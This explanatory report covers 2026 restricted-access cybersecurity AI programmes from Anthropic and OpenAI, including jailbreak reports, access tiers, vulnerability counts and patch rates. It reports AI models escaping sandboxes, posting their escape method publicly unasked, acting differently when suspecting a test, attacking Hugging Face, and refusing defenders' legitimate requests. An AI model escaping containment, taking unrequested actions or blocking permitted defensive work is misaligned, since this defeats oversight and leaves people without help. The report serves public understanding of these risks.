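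The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's launch partners. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and some from competitors. Several found the same flaws, and all of them could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had first responded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that recalling models over a bypass this narrow would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone.

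Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make its product available again. Anthropic says the government gave no details of its concern in the letter. If the test results are accurate, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

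On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported 18 days between the order and its withdrawal. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

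The suspension cut off vetted partners' access to Mythos 5, even though the reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had already removed the cyber safeguards from Mythos 5 for these partners. Its other models stayed available, so defensive work could continue. But a security team that relies on a restricted model now has to allow for a government withdrawing it overnight. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

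Anthropic and several Glasswing partners, Amazon among them, then began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four questions:

1. How far does the technique take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
4. How easily could somebody else obtain it?

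On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, the company and the government could have argued about specific scores in June. But some of the companies drafting the scale also build the models it would be used on, so an outside party would need to check it before a government could rely on it.

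### From chosen partners to applicants

In August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to more defenders without giving them direct access to it. Enterprise customers could run the model inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and lists flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security firms to build the model into their products, and offered $35 million in credits to groups securing open-source software.

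The tool suits a small supplier much better than a login alone would, because it does most of the work that a specialist would otherwise do. It can still be misused, because a list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to an attacker. Anthropic meant the scans for code that the customer owns, and the protection against misuse depends on the customer actually owning the code.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with separate verification programmes for security and for life sciences, as Liu described in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Access to Mythos 5.1 at first remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given security professionals less restricted versions of its Opus and Sonnet models, so that security teams could apply for Mythos as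 well. Anthropic said existing Glasswing members would move to the programme's highest tier.

As of 2 December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
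| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three include the newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November together with Fable 5.2 for the public. An independent researcher with a passport and a phone camera can now apply for a model class that about fifty organisations had access to in April, but the researcher gets a more limited version. Safeguards vary by tier, and Defense Access does not cover writing new exploits. Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent research within the programme's rules. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients.

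Between April and December, Anthropic therefore moved from restricting a model to mainly restricting what its models would do for a given user. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Mythos 5.2 did better than Opus 5.5 at rediscovering known flaws, but the two were roughly equal on Anthropic's other cyber tests. Opus 5.5 is on general sale with safeguards, so anyone who finds a reliable way past them will have much of what the verification programme is supposed to control.

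The public version has meanwhile become less restrictive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the difference came from harmless requests. The figure alone does not show this, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

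Partners also had to trust the models themselves. During testing before the April launch, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off computer) and contact a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic said all severe incidents of this kind involved versions that had not yet received some of its most effective training.

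Later models did better on a related test. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could complete most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, Help Net Security reported. The artificial setting probably exaggerates how often this would happen at a partner's site. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

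The rules for applicants now cover some of the weaknesses that a leak can expose. Organisations in the two higher tiers must use phishing-resistant logins, work on devices they control and run background checks. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require these logins and forbid long-lived access keys. But organisations attest to these controls themselves, so a careless one could still let an intruder in.

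Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page still lists 30 days of data retention as the default. Some customers with an existing exemption can keep it, and Anthropic plans a system that would run its monitoring on data stored in the customer's infrastructure.

At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be the best place for such work. In early December the company was still running the programme itself and could withdraw access at its own discretion from users who broke its policies. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so a European grid operator that wants the fewest restrictions must satisfy both.

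## What the first months of early access fixed

Anthropic published its first detailed results on 22 May 2026, about six weeks after it announced Project Glasswing. By then the company had run Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, while its partners had used it mainly on their own software. Anthropic gave figures for each step, from suspected flaw to repair, only for the open-source work.

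### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

| Open-source work up to 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched, out of those 530 | 75 |

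Six outside security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. Anthropic hired the firms, so this was not an independent audit, but the checkers had to reproduce each flaw. Of the flaws they checked, they confirmed about 91 per cent as real and agreed with the model that 62 per cent were high or critical. Anthropic calculated that, at that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to confirm that it has reached a real bank. wolfSSL's maintainers have since patched it.

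The 530 disclosed flaws include 175 from outside the 1,094 confirmed ones. Some maintainers had asked for the model's findings without waiting for a check, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 such reports, of which the model rated 175 high or critical. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been sent to maintainers.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Its policy gives maintainers 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw, and most maintainers still had much of that time left. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Finally, the people who write patches already had too much to do.

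### The count in November

Later figures show how much of the shortfall was due to lack of time. They cover flaws of all severities, so the baseline must too. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Anthropic said outside firms had reviewed 1,900 by that date. The later figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November.

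| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Patches rose from 6 per cent of reports to 12 per cent, so time helped. But the 90-day window for everything reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from that first group of 1,596, about 60 per cent of the group would still have had no known patch in November. Some of those reports were duplicates or concerned bugs that the maintainers did not consider worth fixing, and Anthropic does not know of every patch. Still, the 90-day window can no longer be the main reason that so many reports have no known patch.

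In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck gives a lower number, 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since September, while Anthropic had added almost 12,000 suspected flaws to its total. The ledger probably understates the repairs, since Garrity has traced 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes the ledger lists.

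Garrity also cites 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but this seems to be a misreading. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the label means that two of the company's own findings turned out to be the same bug. Anthropic marks findings of already known issues as "withdrawn", and the ledger has 419 withdrawn entries, including those withdrawn for other reasons. The duplicates do show that the headline total of suspected flaws includes a good deal of double counting.

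His criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. In September, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty part, so their rating deserves more weight. A count of "high or critical" flaws based only on the model's ratings could therefore be nearly twice as large as it should be.

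### What partners fixed in their own code

In their first month, Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model considered high or critical in severity. Most partners found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

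All these figures come from the companies themselves, passed on by Anthropic, and the total does not show how many flaws the partners had fixed. Most partners had good reason not to publish details of unrepaired flaws, but they also had reason to speak well of a programme that gave them a scarce product and free credits.

Mozilla's result is more informative because it is a count of repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users would have received the repairs without doing anything. Among other partners, Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Microsoft expected its monthly number of patches to keep growing for some time.

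Early access seems to have produced many repairs quickly in the partners' own products, though only Mozilla's count gives a clear idea of how many. A company that searches its own code can give a finding to an engineer who knows the program and is paid to repair it, while an open-source project may have only a few volunteers, or nobody, to do that work.

### The maintainers' side

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer tool that Apple, Microsoft and thousands of application makers build into their products. His accounts are unusually useful because he publishes the results whether the model did well or badly.

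In May, somebody with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's code for Stenberg. It reported five vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw* reported that Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". He also acknowledged that curl is among the most heavily tested programs of its kind, so finding anything new in it was hard.

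By July the curl team had so many vulnerability reports from all sources that it stopped accepting them for the month. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, describes the maintainers' relief at being able to work again on features and documentation they had neglected. Reports to other projects he helps with did not slow down. He knew of no harm from the pause, but said it was too early to be sure.

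In October the curl team brought forward a release to fix 22 vulnerabilities. One was only the third since 2021 that the team had rated high severity. Stenberg credited an Anthropic scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years, according to *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026), a Russian news report. This was a much better result than in May.

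OSS Scanner is a free service that Anthropic opened to established open-source projects on 8 October. It sends the model's findings to maintainers without a human check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes how testers first examined 97 of its high and critical findings from 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was wrong.

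Curl's first full batch, which arrived on 5 November, had 45 reported vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the flaw it described. The team had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few qualified. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but far too long and "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He wrote that curl might leave the programme if later batches were as trivial.

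More favourable accounts are broadly consistent with these numbers. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that only two of the 74 reports he received were false, but just five had led to CVEs. That is 7 per cent, compared with curl's 11 per cent. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports another widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly when they came with a working exploit. In all three accounts, including curl's, the model is usually right that something is wrong with the code. Maintainers still have to work out whether the problem matters, and often have to write the fix.

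Anthropic's errors have added to this work. In October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted all of its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The November dashboard shows only 3,225 such reports, because Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn. If both figures cover the same reports, about a third of those sent were duplicates or mistakes.

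OSS Scanner is meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Unverified findings carry no 90-day deadline, and projects can pause the reports. These terms are sensible but leave out the projects with the fewest people. Other companies have offered to do some of the repair work. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) reported that Red Hat and IBM announced Project Lightwell on 28 May, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. It also reported that Chainguard promised $50 million and 100 engineers and wants to maintain projects that have nobody else. Either offer is far larger than the $4 million that Anthropic donated to open-source security groups at the launch.

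### Did the repairs come in time?

The repairs had to reach users before attackers had a comparable model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long attackers usually wait for one. It found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

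Suppose that on 7 April, the day of the launch, Mythos Preview found a flaw in an open-source component of a hospital-records program. Suppose also that an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview four to seven months (122 to 213 days) later, and that no attacker had anything comparable sooner. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found. For installation, a Red Hat executive estimated that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. His company sells help with patching, but hospitals may well be slower, so 40 days can serve as an optimistic figure.

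The other inputs are assumptions. In the first case below, a security firm checks the flaw within a week and reports it the next day. The second case changes only the patch time, to the full 90 days that Anthropic allows before publication. The third changes only the wait for the check, by putting the flaw at the back of the queue.

| Step | Quick check and patch | Slow patch | Back of the queue |
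|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 7 days | 7 days | about 1,040 days |
| Disclose | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Patch | 14 days | 90 days | 14 days |
| Install | 40 days | 40 days | 40 days |
| Total | 62 days | 138 days | about 1,095 days |

In the quick case, the hospital finishes two months before the earliest date on which attackers catch up. With a slow patch, it finishes 16 days too late if the open-weight model takes four months, but with more than two months to spare if the model takes seven. If the hospital is at the back of the queue, it finishes years too late in either case.

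The queue figure comes from Anthropic's dashboard. Between 22 May and 2 November, the outside firms reviewed 4,476 findings, or about 27 a day. At that rate, they would need about 1,040 days to review the roughly 28,000 findings that nobody had reviewed or sent directly to maintainers. Meanwhile, the models were adding about 91 suspected flaws a day. The rates are approximate because the May count covered only Mythos Preview, while the later one includes other Claude models.

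Anthropic has the most serious findings checked first, so a critical flaw should not wait for years. But there are too many serious findings to check in time. Disclosure, patching and installation take 55 days in the quick case, which leaves 67 to 158 days for checking. The firms could review roughly 1,800 to 4,300 findings in that time, but the model had already rated 6,202 as high or critical by May. Human checking is therefore the limiting step for most of the open-source findings. Sending them to maintainers unchecked, as OSS Scanner does, shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the checking to the maintainers, who are also short of time.

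Partners that search their own code have no such queue, so the result is more likely to depend on installation. An average of 40 days also doesn't show which machines never get the patch. Stenberg describes a call from a large American power company that wanted help updating an old copy of curl's library on its Windows machines. Curl had long since fixed the flaws in that copy, but he couldn't replace the file because an unknown application had installed it, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

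The date when attackers catch up is the least certain part of the example. Four to seven months from 7 April is early August to early November. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 at the longer end of that range behind the closed frontier. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Even with a full year, the firms could have checked only about 8,500 findings early enough to leave time for the rest of the process.

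Attackers may also catch up at finding flaws before they catch up at exploiting them. Security researchers said in June that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). If they are right, the head start ended for some bugs less than three months after the launch. But The Decoder reported that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that outperforms GLM-5.2, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks and couldn't manage the hardest exploits. A skilled criminal can write an exploit for a flaw that a model has found, so progress in finding bugs matters even if these models lag at exploiting them. It would matter less for a novice who needs the model to do both.

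### Two models of the race

Before Glasswing, researchers had theorised about whether making software flaws easier to find favours attackers or defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when both sides invest more in the same activity. They argued that extra investment in finding software flaws can help attackers at first and defenders later.

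Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability p, and defenders repair every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they alone have found, which on average number 100 × p × (1 − p). When each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers can use 9. At 50 per cent, they can use 25. At 90 per cent, the number falls back to 9 because defenders have repaired nearly all the flaws that attackers found.

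This prediction is good news for defenders if AI makes discovery easy enough, but it depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. If they repair only a share r of those flaws, attackers can use 100 × p × (1 − r × p) flaws. With r at 12 per cent, roughly the share of Anthropic's reports with a known patch, and each side finding 90 per cent of the flaws, attackers can use about 80. Whenever r is half or less, more searching by both sides leaves attackers with more flaws to use. The real position is better than this, since many of the unpatched reports describe minor bugs.

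The calculation also leaves out any new flaws beyond the original 100. Curl's developers made more than 300 changes to the code in a little over three weeks this autumn, and any change can introduce a mistake. Defenders could keep the total from growing by checking each change for flaws before release, and several Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview this way.

In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson looked more closely at timing, including how soon attackers have an exploit, how soon the maker has a patch and how fast users install it. They concluded that better vulnerability discovery could help attackers more than defenders. They also found that automating exploits helps attackers more than automating patches helps defenders, but faster installation could matter more than either.

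Installing patches faster can protect hospitals more than writing them faster. If 1,000 hospitals take an average of 40 days to install a patch, they spend a total of 40,000 hospital-days exposed after its release. Halving the installation time would remove 20,000 of those. If the maintainer takes two weeks to write the patch, an AI that wrote it instantly would remove only 14,000 hospital-days of exposure.

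Garfinkel and Dafoe's result describes the position defenders might reach after they have found and repaired most flaws, while Lohn and Jackson's describes the risks before then. The 2026 figures fit Lohn and Jackson's result better so far, because flaws have become much easier to find and repairs have not kept up.

### Had public models already found the same bugs?

If models that anyone could use were finding the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview kept little from attackers. Stenberg's experience supports this view. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months before the test in May. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos found more or better problems.

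Anthropic's own figures also show that defenders can fix many vulnerabilities with a public model. Claude Security customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, over three times the number of known patches from Anthropic's open-source work by November. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those customers were fixing their own code and Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were.

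Firefox is the best evidence on the other side. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Later work with Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes. Mozilla may have searched for longer or more thoroughly the second time, so the newer model may not explain the whole difference. But it still found many flaws in code that the older model had recently searched.

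There is less evidence about whether different people found the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck noted another case, in which the security company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report. These cases are few, but they suggest that leaving a finding in a queue is risky. Anyone else with a good public model could find the same flaw during the wait, and only some of those people will tell the maintainer.

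The claim is therefore largely right for finding ordinary bugs, but much weaker for difficult code and exploits. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. The restriction was easier to justify for the ability to carry out such attacks than for the ability to find bugs.

### Do patches help attackers?

When a program is patched, attackers can compare the old version with the new one, work out the flaw and attack everyone who has not updated. Open-source projects are especially exposed because they often make their repairs in public. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, gives the example of Log4j, a widely used logging component. Somebody reported and fixed a bug there in the open without realising that it was a security problem, and people scrambled to respond once they understood how serious it was.

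A model that writes exploits quickly would make this worse by shortening the time between a patch and the first attack. Withholding patches would leave the flaws open to anyone who found them independently, but maintainers can control how much they reveal and when. Before its October release, the curl team kept the details of the serious flaw secret and gave advance warning to the groups that distribute its software. For flaws reported under its policy, Anthropic normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details.

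Overload may instead push projects to publish reports too early. Under a new policy, Stenberg posted the 45 scanner reports publicly before his team had assessed them, partly so that volunteers could help. The flaws turned out to be minor, so the help was probably worth the risk. But if such a batch included a critical flaw, posting it unread would give attackers a head start.

As of 9 November, VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 CVEs it had traced to Anthropic. One was in Ghost, a publishing program, and let a stranger read a site's database without logging in. If attackers had exploited these flaws at the historical rate of 5 to 6 per cent, they would have exploited 22 to 27 of them.

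Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that the flaws were patched before attackers could exploit them. Many of the flaws had been public for only a few months, so attackers may still exploit them. Companies also often discover an intrusion long after it happens. The count covers only flaws that Anthropic found, reported and received credit for. It would not include a criminal who used another model to find one of the thousands of flaws still waiting to be checked.

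## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI began giving vetted defenders less restricted models in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Anthropic picked about fifty organisations for Glasswing, while OpenAI mostly let defenders apply, then checked who they were and what they wanted to do.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme started with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions meant to stop attackers had also hindered defenders. Individuals could prove their identity to get fewer refusals, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI also offered $10 million in usage credits, aimed at teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

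On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted access to depend on objective criteria, increasingly applied by automatic checks.

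Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the announcement hard to follow. Users verified their identity with a photo of a government document, which a company called Persona processed, but they still had to fill in a separate application form to get the best security tools. His confusion was reasonable, because verification reduced refusals on ordinary models but didn't give access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which also required OpenAI's approval.

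### Opening the programme to government

At the end of April OpenAI opened the programme to vetted US government bodies at every level, from federal to local. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, CNN's Gold quoted Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". Baker also objected to reserving such tools for the largest companies. OpenAI had recently held a workshop in Washington where staff from the Pentagon, the White House and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, tried its latest model.

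The decision let many more public bodies apply, but OpenAI still did the vetting. Baker described one outside influence, the White House, which she expected to give "some guidance" on where to take the work. That leaves a town's water department with very little say compared with the federal government. Vetting also establishes only which agency is applying, not whether a Pentagon office will use the model for defence or for attack.

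OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer access widely. Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

### One request at three levels

On 7 May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber, initially for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) shows how answers to the same requests differed by level of access.

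The first request was for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A defender might want one to confirm that a patch stops the attack. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks which version is installed. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the demonstration and included a practice server to test it on and notes on limiting the damage.

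OpenAI then asked both models to run the demonstration against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access refused and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack on the address, which belonged to a test server, took over the server and reported basic information about it.

The supplier of hospital records software could use the ordinary model to list the hospitals still running an old version. Trusted access would let its engineers test the patch on a copy of the program, and GPT-5.5-Cyber would let them test a hospital's real server, with the hospital's permission.

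OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than the ordinary GPT-5.5, so the public model already had the skill, behind safeguards. In a simulated attack on a company network by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three of ten, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. OpenAI was selling the public a model roughly as capable, on that test, as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to release, so OpenAI's approach depended much more on its safeguards working.

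### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), trusted access became part of Daybreak, a wider set of security products that OpenAI launched in May. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders still faced high refusal rates from all the leading developers' models. OpenAI responded on 10 August with two tiers.

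Daybreak Blue is for most defenders. It gives them general-purpose models without the separate filters that screen security requests, although the models themselves still refuse some requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber, and covers authorised test attacks and exploit writing.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a measure of the difference. The company collected advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several exploits, and counted how often each model complied:

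| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to requests of this kind. The test leaves out code review and incident response, which Blue is meant for, so it is weak evidence of how useful Blue is to a hospital's security team. The results suggest that a criminal who gained access to Blue would still have trouble getting help with a sophisticated attack.

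Red also provides some extra capability, though not on every task. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of turning known flaws into exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on a harder test when it was run at its standard length.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber on other people's software and reported finding more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system. The only repair it described from this work was Google's fix for a serious flaw in Chrome. Its best repair figure is older and comes from Codex Security, a code-scanning product that had "contributed to" fixing more than 3,000 high or critical vulnerabilities by April. That is nearly five times the 629 known patches from Anthropic's open-source work by November. But "contributed to" is vague, OpenAI did the counting, and it did not say how many fixes depended on trusted access.

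A hospital with no security staff is unlikely to apply for either tier, but it may be able to hire one of the sixteen companies named in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), among them IBM, Accenture and Cloudflare. These partners use the models on a customer's behalf and can't pass the access on. This lets OpenAI help weak defenders without vetting each one, provided the defenders can pay.

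### What an applicant has to prove

By late November, OpenAI required individual applicants to be at least 18 and have a paid account. They had to set up two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key, and then verify their identity. The key is a small device the user must have at hand, so no one can sign in with a stolen password alone. OpenAI could still reject applicants who passed every check.

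An administrator applies on behalf of an organisation. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security skills, its planned work and the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, purpose and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor gives OpenAI a lot of discretion, which fits poorly with April's promise of objective criteria. A security company with thousands of customers can easily show this ability, but a hospital's two-person team probably can't. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

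After approval, an administrator still has to turn on the access for particular staff or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming app, the user also has to switch it on before making a request. This is a sensible precaution, because a company might otherwise apply the same permissions to a chatbot on its public website.

No user may resell access or build it into products for customers, and all users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Even Red keeps some safeguards. Using the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red, and the model accepts requests only from network addresses registered in advance.

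OpenAI's checks are weak at confirming permission. It can compare a face with a passport, but it can't easily find out whether a user has a hospital's consent to attack its server, so it relies on signed declarations and monitoring. Monitoring requires OpenAI to see what people do, and it warned in April that it might limit access for customers who did not want their data kept.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

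In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI did not find out for about a week. Forlini reported that Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face's staff fight the attack, so the staff turned to an open Chinese model. Safeguards had blocked a defender, even though anyone could use an open model that nobody could restrict. A trusted access programme would have helped only if Hugging Face had applied beforehand, since a company can't wait for a review during an attack.

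OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the company's own risk policy, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
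- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence for the rating. Staff told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no further hints. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. Two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory are weak evidence that Astra can break into "many" systems, so the rating may be cautious. Because the rating determined who could use the model's attacking skills, it was better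 to err on the side of caution.

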